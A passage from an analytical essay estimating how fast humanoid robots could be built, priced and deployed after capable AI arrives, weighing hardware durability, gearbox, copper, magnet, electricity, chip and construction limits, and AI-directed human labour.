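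A glove that staff can change in minutes would be a sensible way to deal with wear on robot hands. Factories already replace drill bits and conveyor belts on a schedule, and fingers do not have to last for decades if they are cheap and easy to swap. Tesla's fingers are not yet cheap or easy to swap, and its difficulties support Brooks's view that durable, human-like hands are much harder to make than arms.

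Tesla's software is weak as well. Optimus can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that the robots working in Tesla's factories do specific, programmed tasks in closely supervised areas, and that most of the others are for testing and collecting data. Musk has acknowledged problems with the AI's design.

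Engineers have often controlled Optimus remotely at public events, according to Mint's *Inside Elon Musk’s Optimus robot project*. These events have in effect been public teleoperation tests, and in short performances the robot's body has been more capable than its software. Working eight hours a day in a factory is a much harder test of the body.

Physical Intelligence has made more progress on new tasks while using simpler hardware. The heavy arms that folded shirts had two-fingered grippers, which are sturdier than Tesla's hands and easier to control. Companies may therefore get useful robots sooner by pairing good software with simple grippers than by waiting for human-like hands.

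### Which jobs need better minds and which need better bodies

Software is the main limit on robots sorting, packing, folding laundry, loading machines and opening containers. People can already do most of these jobs by controlling existing robots, often with simple grippers, and the robots' own software is improving quickly. Robots should be able to do these jobs on their own soon after AI gets good at learning movement. A 3-year lag is plausible for many of them in warehouses and factories, where employers can arrange the work to suit a robot.

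The evidence on finer work is mixed. People operating a robot can pick up a spoon or uncap a pen, but they take several times as long as they would by hand, and nobody has shown how much of the delay would disappear with better software. Slow robots could still be useful. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed for 24 hours a day would do six hours' worth of a person's work. It might be fast enough to assemble electronics overnight, but would be too slow to serve a queue of customers.

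Bodies are the main limit in jobs that need a hand to be soft, sensitive and durable at once, such as threading cables through car doors all day or helping a frail person dress. Better AI could design a new finger in an afternoon, but proving that it lasts would take longer. Repeating the Sawyer robot's 35,000 hours in an Oregon factory would take four years of nonstop operation. Engineers can shorten such tests by running many fingers at once under heavier loads than normal, but these tests may miss faults that appear only with age. Several rounds of redesign and testing would be consistent with a lag of 10 to 15 years for these jobs. A 30-year lag would require most redesigns to fail, or companies to keep trying to copy the human hand when a simpler one would do.

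## How fast robots can be built and put to work

Once engineers have a robot that does manual work well, manufacturers still have to mass-produce it at a price employers will pay. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that factories could be making a billion robots a year within five years, but said it could take much longer.

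Todd starts with humanoid robots that cost about $100,000 each, with perhaps 10,000 built a year. The cost of solar power has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of production, and he assumes robots would follow the same learning curve. Ten doublings would raise output about a thousandfold and cut the cost of each robot to $100,000 × 0.8¹⁰, about $10,700.

Todd arrives at a billion robots a year by comparing the weights of cars and robots. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted car factories could produce half that total weight in robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds up to a billion.

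### Prices, car factories and wartime aircraft

The price forecast depends heavily on the learning curve. Todd mentions estimates of 5 to 40 percent for other industries. After ten doublings, the robot would cost $60,000 on a 5 percent curve and $600 on a 40 percent curve.

Humanoids have only a short price record of their own. The market-research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, worth over $740 million, according to UDN's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台*. That is about $30,000 each. Shipments had risen 432 percent in a year and their total value 323 percent, so the average price had fallen by about a fifth. Shipments had doubled about 2.4 times, so the price fell only 9 percent per doubling. At that rate, ten doublings would bring a $100,000 robot down to just under $40,000. This is weak evidence, because the average price also changes when buyers switch between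 cheap and expensive models.

Many of the robots behind that average are unsuitable for factory work. The Chinese maker Unitree sells its G1 for $13,500, mostly for research, teaching or entertainment, according to IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026). McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the cost of parts for a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000.

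Comparing robots with cars by weight is the weakest step in Todd's estimate, because a robot has many more motors and joints per kilogram. A $30,000 car costs about $20 a kilogram. Even McKinsey's cheapest set of parts would cost $375 a kilogram in an 80-kilogram robot.

An estimate based on floor space is lower. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of the research group Epoch AI estimate that a humanoid factory could make 0.09 robots per square foot each year, compared with about 0.1 cars in a car plant. If every car factory switched to making humanoids, they would make about 80 million a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. The estimate for robots is optimistic because it assumes that Agility Robotics will reach 60 percent of a production target it is still far from meeting.

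Five years is also very fast by wartime standards. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in that time means growing output tenfold every year. During the Second World War, American fighter plane output grew 2.8-fold a year, according to Denain and Rivière. The fastest growth in their comparison was in American synthetic rubber, at 4.65-fold a year. Robot output would take about 11 years to reach a billion a year at the fighter plane rate, and seven and a half at the rubber rate. If it doubled every year, as Tesla's car production often did, it would take 17 years.

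Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in the past. A twofold speedup would cut the 11 years to about five and a half, close to his five-year figure. Making a billion robots a year within five years is therefore conceivable, but it would take wartime urgency, a lot of help from AI, and getting far more robots out of car factories than their floor space would suggest.

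### Gearboxes and new factories

Denain and Rivière also looked at what manufacturers would need to buy and build. They imagine that robots able to do most manual work create enormous demand at the end of 2027, and ask how many humanoids a year the world could be making by the end of 2030. They assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion and that robots do not help build robots.

Building new factories would take much of the first year. In China, a company can build one in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint, while in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. They would need about 40,000 people to build the factories and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them.

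The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a robot needs a gearbox at each major joint to trade speed for force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 gearboxes. The fairly simple design that Denain and Rivière use includes six planetary gearboxes, a type that suits joints carrying heavy loads, such as the hips. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful by comparison, though the magnets in the motors are a separate concern.

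Gearbox makers could expand quickly, because they work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need the clean rooms chipmakers need. Denain and Rivière think very strong demand could raise output tenfold to thirtyfold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Allowing for delays in building factories, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands, because a hand as complicated as Tesla's, with roughly 50 actuators (the motors and gears that move its joints), could triple the number of gearboxes per robot.

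These estimates are more convincing than Todd's because they are based on counts of actual parts. They are probably too low if AI has already matched people at cognitive work, since AI could then design the production lines and manage the suppliers.

Suppose factories reach 10 million robots a year after three years. A robot that worked at human speed for 18 hours a day would do the work of about 3.3 full-time employees, so each year's production would add the equivalent of 33 million workers. If output then grew at the wartime aircraft rate, there would be about 600 million robots four years later, enough to do the work of two billion people if none wore out. Even with this very fast expansion, replacing most of the world's manual labour would take about seven years from the arrival of capable robots.

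### How many humanoids there are

Market-research firms disagree on how many humanoids companies shipped in 2025. Omdia counted about 13,000, according to TechNode (2026), and IDC counted about 18,000, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a figure between the two.

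Output has since risen steeply. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint's forecast of more than 50,000 for the whole year therefore looks likely to be right. IDC expects more than 750,000 in 2030, which would require shipments to roughly double every year until then.

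Nearly all of these robots come from Chinese companies. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) and TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) both cite IDC for the first half of the year. The 77.9% figure may refer to robots delivered in China and the 95% figure to robots made by Chinese companies. China's lead makes rapid expansion more likely because its companies build factories quickly and have many of the parts suppliers nearby.

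But most humanoids do not do manual jobs. In the first half of 2026, more than 60 percent went into entertainment, research and data collection, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. Theme parks, shops and reception desks accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. AGIBOT, for example, expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Six-month doubling times are therefore a poor guide to how quickly employers will buy robots for manual work, because a theme park can use a robot that would be useless on a production line.

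Tesla wants to expand faster than any other company. Lambert reported in September that it built a few dozen Optimus robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August, and was aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Its eventual target for the Fremont factory in California is 20,000 a week, or about a million a year. That is twice as many humanoids as the world's current gearbox production could support, though Tesla designs its own gears.

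In October Musk said that reaching 20,000 robots a week would take at least a year, according to Lambert. Reaching that rate by the end of 2027 would require output to double about every three months from its August level. Tesla has put off deliveries to outside customers until around the end of 2027 while its engineers work on the robot's hands, AI and durability.

So far, Tesla has found it easier to convert the car factory than to finish designing the robot. It stopped making cars on that part of the site in May and cleared the old line in 46 days, according to Teslarati. By October it had installed most of the equipment for a million robots a year, in a space that used to produce far fewer cars. If the line ever runs at that rate, Todd's comparison by weight will look more accurate than the one by floor space.

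### What humanoids do in factories

The BMW trial in South Carolina is one of the best-documented uses of a humanoid robot in a factory. Figure AI's Figure 02 robot had to place sheet-metal parts to within 5 millimetres. It loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, according to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* and BMW Group. In April 2025 a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that one robot was doing this work, two months after Figure AI's chief executive boasted of a "fleet".

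Each load consisted of three parts, so the robot averaged 24 loads an hour, or one every two and a half minutes, but the job required one every 84 seconds. The robot may have been too slow, or it may have had to wait for the line. Figure AI also set targets of more than 99 percent loading accuracy and no human interventions in a shift, but published no results for either. The forearm, which has a lot of wiring and moving parts in a small space, broke down more than any other part of the robot.

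BMW was satisfied enough to continue. It found that movements learned in the laboratory transferred to the factory faster than expected. The company is now testing a newer Figure robot on a harder job at the same plant, sorting parts into the order the assembly line needs. In Leipzig, BMW planned to start a pilot in summer 2026 with a humanoid on wheels.

At the Chinese bearing workshop, 15 of Leju Robotics' Kuavo robots work at 15 stations and handle more than ten types of part. They are still less than half as fast as a skilled worker, who takes 15 seconds per load, and the next target is to match that speed, according to City News Service.

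Larger orders are coming, but companies are cautious. The British company Humanoid plans to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots in the factories of Schaeffler, a German industrial supplier, by 2032, according to Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*. The rollout starts at two German sites between December 2026 and June 2027, with moving boxes among the first jobs. Schaeffler will also sell Humanoid at least a million actuators over five years. At 20 to 40 per robot, that is enough for 25,000 to 50,000 robots, so Humanoid evidently expects many other customers. But Schaeffler would probably install its robots in less than six years if it were sure of recovering its money within months.

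### Why 99 percent reliability is too low

At BMW's required pace, a robot would make 429 loads in a ten-hour shift. If it got 99 percent of them right, it would get about four wrong, which one person could easily deal with.

Mistakes become a bigger problem when many robots depend on each other. One line at the bearing maker has about 27 workstations. If every station succeeded 99 percent of the time, only 76 percent of parts would get through all 27 without a mistake (0.99²⁷). At a pace of one part every 84 seconds, something would go wrong about every five minutes. If each mistake stopped the line for a minute, the factory would lose about a sixth of its output. For 99 percent of parts to get through without a mistake, each station would have to succeed 99.96 percent of the time.

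Manufacturers can reduce the damage from a stopped station by keeping a few extra parts between stations, so that the others can carry on. Robots can also correct their own mistakes. A robot that loads parts successfully 99 percent of the time would need help only once in a thousand loads if it detected when it dropped a part and recovered nine times out of ten.

Reliability also determines how many robots one technician can look after. At a 98 percent success rate, each Kuavo fails about every half hour. If each failure takes three minutes to fix, one technician can keep up with ten robots at most. If the robots were sped up to take 15 seconds per load but were no more reliable, they would fail more often, and the technician could keep up with only four. With a success rate of 99.9 percent, the technician could manage about 80 of the faster robots.

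### The cost of a useful hour

A useful hour is the amount of work a person does in an hour. A robot's cost per useful hour is the total hourly cost of buying, repairing, supervising and powering it, divided by its speed relative to a person.

The table assumes that a robot runs for 20,000 hours over three years, or about 18 hours a day. It follows Todd in assuming that repairs cost a third of the purchase price each year. It also assumes that one technician, paid $30 an hour, looks after ten robots, and that power and computing cost $1 an hour. Todd thought that running the AI might cost as much as $10 an hour at first, but that this cost would fall by roughly two-thirds every year.

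| Cost per hour | $100,000 robot | $30,000 robot | $10,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $5.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Repairs | $5.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Supervision | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Power and computing | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total, which is the cost of a useful hour at human speed | $14.00 | $7.00 | $5.00 |
| Cost of a useful hour at 40 percent of human speed | $35.00 | $17.50 | $12.50 |

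The median American in transport and material moving earns about $21 an hour. At 40 percent of human speed, the $100,000 robot is much more expensive than that worker and the $30,000 robot is slightly cheaper. Todd estimates less than $1 an hour for a $10,000 robot because he assumes it works at human speed without supervision. Once robots are cheap, supervision costs more than the machine, so making them more reliable saves more money than cutting their price further.

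A slow robot also takes disproportionately long to pay for itself. In the ideal case, a $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work repays its cost in 1,000 hours. If the work is worth $21 an hour and the robot costs $5.50 an hour to run, it saves its owner $15.50 an hour at human speed and repays its cost in about 1,900 hours, or three and a half months. At 40 percent of human speed, it replaces only $8.40 of labour an hour, which leaves $2.90 after running costs. Repaying its cost then takes more than 10,000 hours, or about 19 months, which is over five times as long for a 2.5-fold drop in speed.

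The $100,000 robot would repay its cost in about 15 months if it worked at human speed. At 40 percent of human speed it never would, because it costs $9 an hour to run and would replace only $8.40 of labour an hour.

All of this depends on the robot lasting. If Optimus wore out after a month of non-stop use, as Musk fears it might, even a $10,000 robot would cost about $14 an hour to buy, or $34 for an hour's worth of human work if it worked at 40 percent of human speed. Current sales are consistent with these estimates. The research firm Interact Analysis attributes demand for humanoids to subsidies, partnerships and small trials, and considers the hardware not durable enough, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Humanoid Robots to Experience Uptick in Demand in China, U.S. Markets*.

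### Humanoids and specialised machines

A factory that makes the same part for years has little reason to buy a humanoid. A fixed robot arm can do the kind of loading job the bearing maker has in as little as 10 seconds, so one arm can do the work of nearly four Kuavos. BMW's body shop in South Carolina, where the single Figure robot worked, has more than 2,600 conventional robots, according to BMW Group. Toyota may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, but most would be conventional industrial robots, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026).

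Humanoids make more sense when the work keeps changing. Small manufacturers often switch products, and a fixed arm has to be adapted after each change of tools, so people still do much of the loading by hand. Suppose a fixed arm costs $60,000 to install and $10,000 to adapt to each new product, while four humanoids that do the same work cost $120,000 to install and $1,000 to retrain each time. The humanoids become cheaper overall at the seventh change of product. This assumes that retraining is quick. If each new product took another 15,000 practice grasps, as the Kuavos needed at first, retraining would take far too long for a workshop that changed products every week.

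Mobile robots also have an advantage in jobs spread over a large area. In BMW's new trial, the Figure robot picks parts from containers where they may have shifted or turned, places them in the right slots, and pulls a heavy cart along the line. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) argues that fixed arms cannot do this. That is a fair point about fixed arms, but a wheeled robot with two arms might do the job just as well, since factory floors are flat.

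Mass production could eventually favour general-purpose robots. A company that designs a machine for one job may sell only a few hundred, too few for its unit costs to fall much with experience, whereas a robot that could do a thousand jobs might sell in the millions. Cheap humanoids could then take over work that a specialised machine would do faster. But factories already buy about 570,000 robot arms a year, over thirty times the number of humanoids made in 2025, and better AI would make those arms more adaptable too. A company building a new factory can also arrange it around fixed arms and conveyor belts, so a shortage of good humanoids would delay new factories less than it would delay work in existing buildings.

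## Materials, energy, chips and construction time

Robots that could do any manual job would still need copper, electricity, computer chips and buildings. If any of these ran short, industry could not double every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tightens these limits one at a time and recalculates the maximum growth rate. The starting rate is 0.79 a year, which means doubling about every ten and a half months. It assumes that plants run round the clock and all output is reinvested.

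### Ores and magnets

Mining companies dig up the richest ore first, so as an economy grows, each tonne of metal takes more rock, machinery and energy. Binder represents this by increasing the equipment that mines and wells need for the same output. The table shows the resulting annual growth rates.

| Equipment needed per unit extracted | All extraction | Oil and gas only | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only |
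|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 5 times | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 10 times | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 20 times | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

If all extraction needed 20 times as much equipment, the doubling time would rise to about four years, mostly because of oil and gas. Metals have little effect because mining is only about 1 percent of output, according to Binder. Over the first several doublings, Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much equipment, and iron about one and a half times as much. Together, these increases would lower growth by only about 0.02 a year.

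Copper is the metal most likely to be a problem. Typical ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent now, so miners have to process four times as much rock per tonne of copper. Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would have them mining ore with 0.15 percent copper. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The reassuring figures therefore hold for only about three doublings, which could take less than three years at the maximum growth rate. After that, manufacturers would have to replace much of the copper with aluminium, which makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one carrying the same current but weighs half as much, and motors wound with aluminium are about 30 percent larger. The extra size would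 be awkward inside a robot's wrist but wouldn't matter in most factory machinery.

Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, are plentiful over decades but can be scarce in any one year. Known reserves exceed 90 million tonnes, enough for more than 230 years at the 2024 rate of mining. The main supply problem is dysprosium, which lets magnets work at high temperatures and makes up 2 to 4 percent of their weight. It comes mostly from clays in southern China and Myanmar, mixed with much larger amounts of other rare earths that few people want. Producing one tonne of dysprosium can require mining and processing 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths.

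If each humanoid contained a kilogram of heat-resistant magnets, making ten million robots a year would take 200 to 400 tonnes of dysprosium. Getting that much would mean mining 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes of rare earths, or 3 to 10 percent of the world's 2024 output. Making a billion robots a year would take up to ten times the 2024 output. Known reserves could supply that for at least 20 years, but mining would have to expand enormously.

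A government can also cut off supply much faster than anyone else can open a mine. China imposed new limits on rare earths in October 2025, and within a week the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, was preparing for disruption, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Investor.bg's *Поръчките на ASML надминаха очакванията, докато AI надпреварата подкрепя търсенето* (2025). Robot makers outside China could use ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. The motors would have to be bigger and heavier, which would work for a conveyor belt but not for a robot finger, so a magnet shortage would hurt humanoids more than fixed machines.

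### Electricity and oil

Electricity is the slowest major industry to expand. A modest shift of steel and labour can double machinery production within months, because machinery is a small industry today. There is less room for such a shift in electricity, which is already a large industry, and the American grid needs about $7.60 of equipment for every dollar of power it produces in a year. Most of the extra demand for electricity would come from making metal, machines and buildings. The robots themselves would use little of it. Each draws about a kilowatt, so ten million would need 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors.

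Oil would run short first. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and has about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels left. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today. Making three more sets would take the remaining 1,500 billion, so oil would run out once the stock of buildings and equipment had quadrupled. That calculation leaves out the oil people would burn in vehicles and furnaces during the expansion. With that oil included, Binder estimates that the first doubling alone would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. If each later addition of the same size took as much, oil would run out when the stock was only two and a half to three times its present size.

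This would not stop growth by itself. There is enough natural gas for an economy eight to ten times as large, and far more coal. Chemical plants can turn either into liquid fuel. But burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate, so a rapidly growing economy would have to run mostly on electricity from other sources. Electric machines need about a third as much energy as the fuel-burning ones they replace, so electricity use would rise by only 42 percent for the same output, according to Binder. But supplying that electricity would take more equipment than today's supply does.

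The table shows the maximum growth rate if a single source supplied all the power, using American government projections of costs.

| Source of all electricity | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Solar and wind without storage can't supply power on demand, so the realistic growth rate for 2030 is 0.45 to 0.50 per year, a doubling about every year and a half. An economy that kept using fossil fuels would grow faster, at 0.58, even if oil and gas needed five times today's equipment. Giving up fossil fuels would therefore slow growth more than running low on them would, at least for the first few doublings.

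In later work on energy, Binder explains why electricity has such a large effect. An industry's payback time is how long it would take to produce enough of its own product to build a copy of itself, including whatever its suppliers use. Steelmaking would take about 19 days, but electricity from today's solar farms would take almost 19 months. An economy powered by those farms could therefore grow no faster than 0.64 a year (one divided by 1.57 years), however quickly it made steel.

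### Power at night

A reader objected that four hours of batteries would not keep a solar-powered factory running through the night. Binder agreed that four hours was too little and that batteries could be expensive.

A rough estimate of annual growth is one divided by the number of years of output that the economy holds as equipment. At 2030 costs, adding four hours of batteries to solar power raises that number from about 1.5 years (1/0.68) to 2.2 (1/0.45). If twelve hours of batteries added three times as much, the total would be 3.7 years and growth would fall to about 0.27 a year, doubling output every two and a half years. Growth would be faster with a mix of power sources, since nuclear plants run at night and wind often blows then. Some factories could also reduce the need for batteries by doing their most energy-intensive work by day.

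Power companies can build batteries quickly. The United States added 17.75 gigawatts of large-scale storage in 2025, up 52 percent on the year before, according to S&P Global's *How battery storage is transforming the power grid* (2026). It cites forecasts of another 100 gigawatts or more through 2030, which is only slightly more per year than in 2025. But those forecasts assume ordinary demand for electricity, so they don't show how fast the industry could grow if an industrial boom made power extremely valuable.

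Binder's longer answer is a solar power system designed to copy itself as fast as possible. Its panels are thin plastic films that robots unroll on the ground and replace after a year. Iron-air batteries supply power overnight. They turn iron ore into iron as they charge, and the iron rusts as they discharge, so their main ingredient costs almost nothing. Even with 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Binder calculates that, including the energy and time needed to build the factories, the system could double in as little as 16 days.

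That rebuts the claim that storage must always keep growth slow, but it doesn't justify the estimate for 2030, because the design assumes decades of engineering progress. Its solar cells are not yet in mass production, its batteries waste almost half the energy put into them, and one of the battery catalysts has to last a year, though laboratories have run it for only hundreds of hours. The 16-day limit also applies only to the power system. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could well take longer to double because they have longer supply chains.

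### Advanced chips

Robots also need computing power, and chip plants are among the hardest factories to build. A leading plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States supposes that AI could do all office work at ten times human speed and that capable humanoid robots arrived tomorrow. The engineer predicts that output of advanced chips would then grow 17 or 18 percent a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14 percent.

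In this view, robots would add little because advanced chip plants already run without people except for maintenance and repairs. AI could find the causes of defects much faster, but it would need real defects to study, because the thousands of steps in making a chip affect each other in ways nobody can fully simulate. A single batch can take months to complete these steps. New plants would also have to wait for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only ASML makes these machines, and each takes seven to nine months to assemble and install.

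These are good reasons to doubt that chip output could double within a year of robots arriving, but weaker reasons to expect growth to stay below 20 percent for long. A slow production process doesn't stop companies from building more plants at the same time. The engineer calls the prediction "ultimately a guess".

ASML's planned growth already looks faster than the engineer predicted. The company expects to be able to make about 65 of its standard extreme ultraviolet machines in 2026 and 30 percent more in 2027, and in July it was considering another 30 percent increase for 2028, according to ASML (2026). By October it was considering perhaps a dozen more than the 110 planned for 2028, as Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports. The engineer would concede the prediction was wrong if AI helped the company reach 200 machines a year within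 two years. If ASML kept expanding by 30 percent a year, its output would double every 2.6 years, which is much faster than the engineer expects for chips but still too slow for an economy that doubles every year.

Customers already want more machines than ASML can supply. *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) reports that ASML does not expect to meet demand in 2027 or 2028, that customers wait more than a year for an order, and that the first phase of its new Dutch site will not be finished until 2029. An analyst quoted in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026) estimated that the chipmaker TSMC would get 38 machines in 2027 when it wanted about 45. The Samsung engineer blames ASML's specialised suppliers for slow growth, but ASML's chief executive says they are not the limit, according to Khaleej Times. ASML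 has also started asking for large down payments, which suggests it worries that orders might disappear after it expands to fill them.

Binder, posting as djbinder, argues instead that chips are a small part of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, so investors could make up for long waits by building more chip plants. This works only if more spending produces more chips. If nobody could expand lithography faster than 30 percent a year, advanced chips would limit growth however little they cost. Binder also acknowledges that a shortage within a larger industry could go unnoticed in the model.

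How soon a shortage would begin depends mostly on how much computing each robot needs. Binder assumes that a robot needs as much as a human brain, using an estimate of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A server with eight advanced chips can do about 30 times that and costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, so computing would cost about $14,000 per robot. Ten million robots a year would need 2.7 million chips. But the highest plausible estimates for the brain are 10,000 times the lowest. If a robot needed 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, that computing would cost $1.4 million, far more than the robot's body, and ten million robots would need 270 million chips.

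Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase could slow growth a lot, but expects the slowdown to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling. Even a tenfold increase in the price of robots and chips cuts the growth rate in the model from 0.79 to 0.46, although Binder writes in the August article that it would not affect growth significantly.

More efficient software could make up for slow chip production. If the computing each robot needed halved every year, 30 percent more chips would be enough for 2.6 times as many robots. Robots could also use less advanced chips for some of their work, and ASML plans to expand production of the machines that print those by 30 percent in 2027 as well. Chips therefore seem unlikely to limit the production of the first few million robots unless each one needs far more computing than a brain. They could become a serious constraint after the number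 of robots had doubled a few more times, especially if data centres were competing for the same chips.

### Time to build

A half-finished factory uses up steel and concrete without producing anything. In an economy that doubles every year, this loses a lot of output, because the same materials could have gone into something already making more machines.

Builders use materials throughout construction, so the average delay before materials become useful is about half the construction time. If a factory takes two years to build, the first beams go in two years before it opens and the last machines shortly before. The table uses this rule to convert Binder's results into construction times.

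| Time to build each structure | Average wait | Growth per year if equipment works at once | Growth per year if equipment waits three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 2 years | 1 year | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 4 years | 2 years | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Most factories take one to two years to build, so ordinary construction times would lower growth to between 0.60 and 0.68 if equipment worked immediately. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is close to the six-month row. Binder thinks robots working day and night could cut typical times to between three and six months. Some steps would still take as long as they do now. Concrete, for instance, often needs about a month to reach full strength.

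Even a long delay does not stop growth, as a simple formula shows. If an economy would grow at rate r with no delay, and all its new equipment waits L years before it starts work, it grows at the rate g for which g × e^(gL) = r. With r at 0.79 a year and a six-month wait, g is 0.59, close to the 0.58 in Binder's full model. Delays reduce growth by a larger share when growth is faster. With r at 2 a year, the same wait cuts growth to 1.13, a loss of more than two-fifths instead of a quarter. Estimates that output could double every four to eight months therefore depend heavily on very fast construction.

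With construction delays included, an electric economy also grows more slowly than Binder's main estimate of a doubling every 1.2 years. That estimate accounts for the move away from fossil fuels only by doubling the equipment needed for extraction. This lowers the growth rate to 0.70 per year before delays, whereas the separate calculation for nuclear power or solar with batteries gives 0.45 to 0.50. Applying the formula with the delay of about three and a half months that Binder's figures imply lowers this to between 0.40 and 0.44, so output would double every 19 to 21 months. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take more than three years, which is still several times as fast as the world economy grows today.

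### Shortages that end and shortages that last

Poor ore, expensive electricity and slow construction lower the growth rate for as long as they last, because they make every new factory more expensive or slower to build. A queue for equipment may only delay the start of growth. Power transformers, for example, take about three months to make, but customers wait years for them because of earlier orders. *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts the three months but leaves out the queue, since manufacturers can clear it by building more transformer plants.

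This is reasonable only if the supplier can eventually grow as fast as its customers. Suppose demand for lithography machines doubled every year while ASML's output rose 30 percent a year. After three years, customers would want eight times as many machines, but ASML would be making only 2.2 times as many. The queue would get longer every year, and chipmakers' growth would fall towards 30 percent.

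Permits would similarly delay the first factories without slowing the later ones, provided officials could deal with twice as many applications every year. Little machinery sits idle while a company waits for permission, and a company that expects to expand can apply early. Binder's faster estimates leave out this delay by assuming that regulation takes no time, which is unrealistic in most countries. Export controls on magnets could also delay robot makers by a few years, until mines and refineries opened elsewhere or engineers found a way to use weaker magnets.

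A three-year robot lag would leave little time to clear these queues, since a single chip plant can take four years to build. Over a ten-year lag, ASML could increase its output almost 14-fold by growing 30 percent a year, with people still doing the manual work. Suppliers may not want to expand capacity for robots that don't exist yet, but demand from data centres already gives chipmakers and power companies a reason to expand.

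## People doing physical work under AI direction

If AI can plan nearly any job but robots still can't do the physical work, employers can hire people and let AI direct them. A worker might wear a camera and an earpiece while AI watches the work and explains each step. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI could also use recordings of the work to redesign a whole factory's processes, and coordinate many people on a complicated project by adjusting the plan as they work. None of this needs better robots, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at cognitive work. In the debate with Cotra, Lee said a society run this way might be possible ten years or more before robots could do everything people do at a competitive cost.

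### Where a tenfold gain would come from

Davidson and Hadshar get their guess of a tenfold rise in physical output by multiplying three gains. Better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. The product is 12, which they round to 10.

Doubling what each worker produces would be hard. Davidson and Hadshar cite two studies of how much output varies between workers in the same job. These imply that someone three standard deviations above the mean, better than all but about one worker in 740, produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. They round this up to 2 because AI might make people better than today's best workers. But some of the best workers' advantage must come from strength, stamina and practised hands, which workers can't get from instructions through an earpiece.

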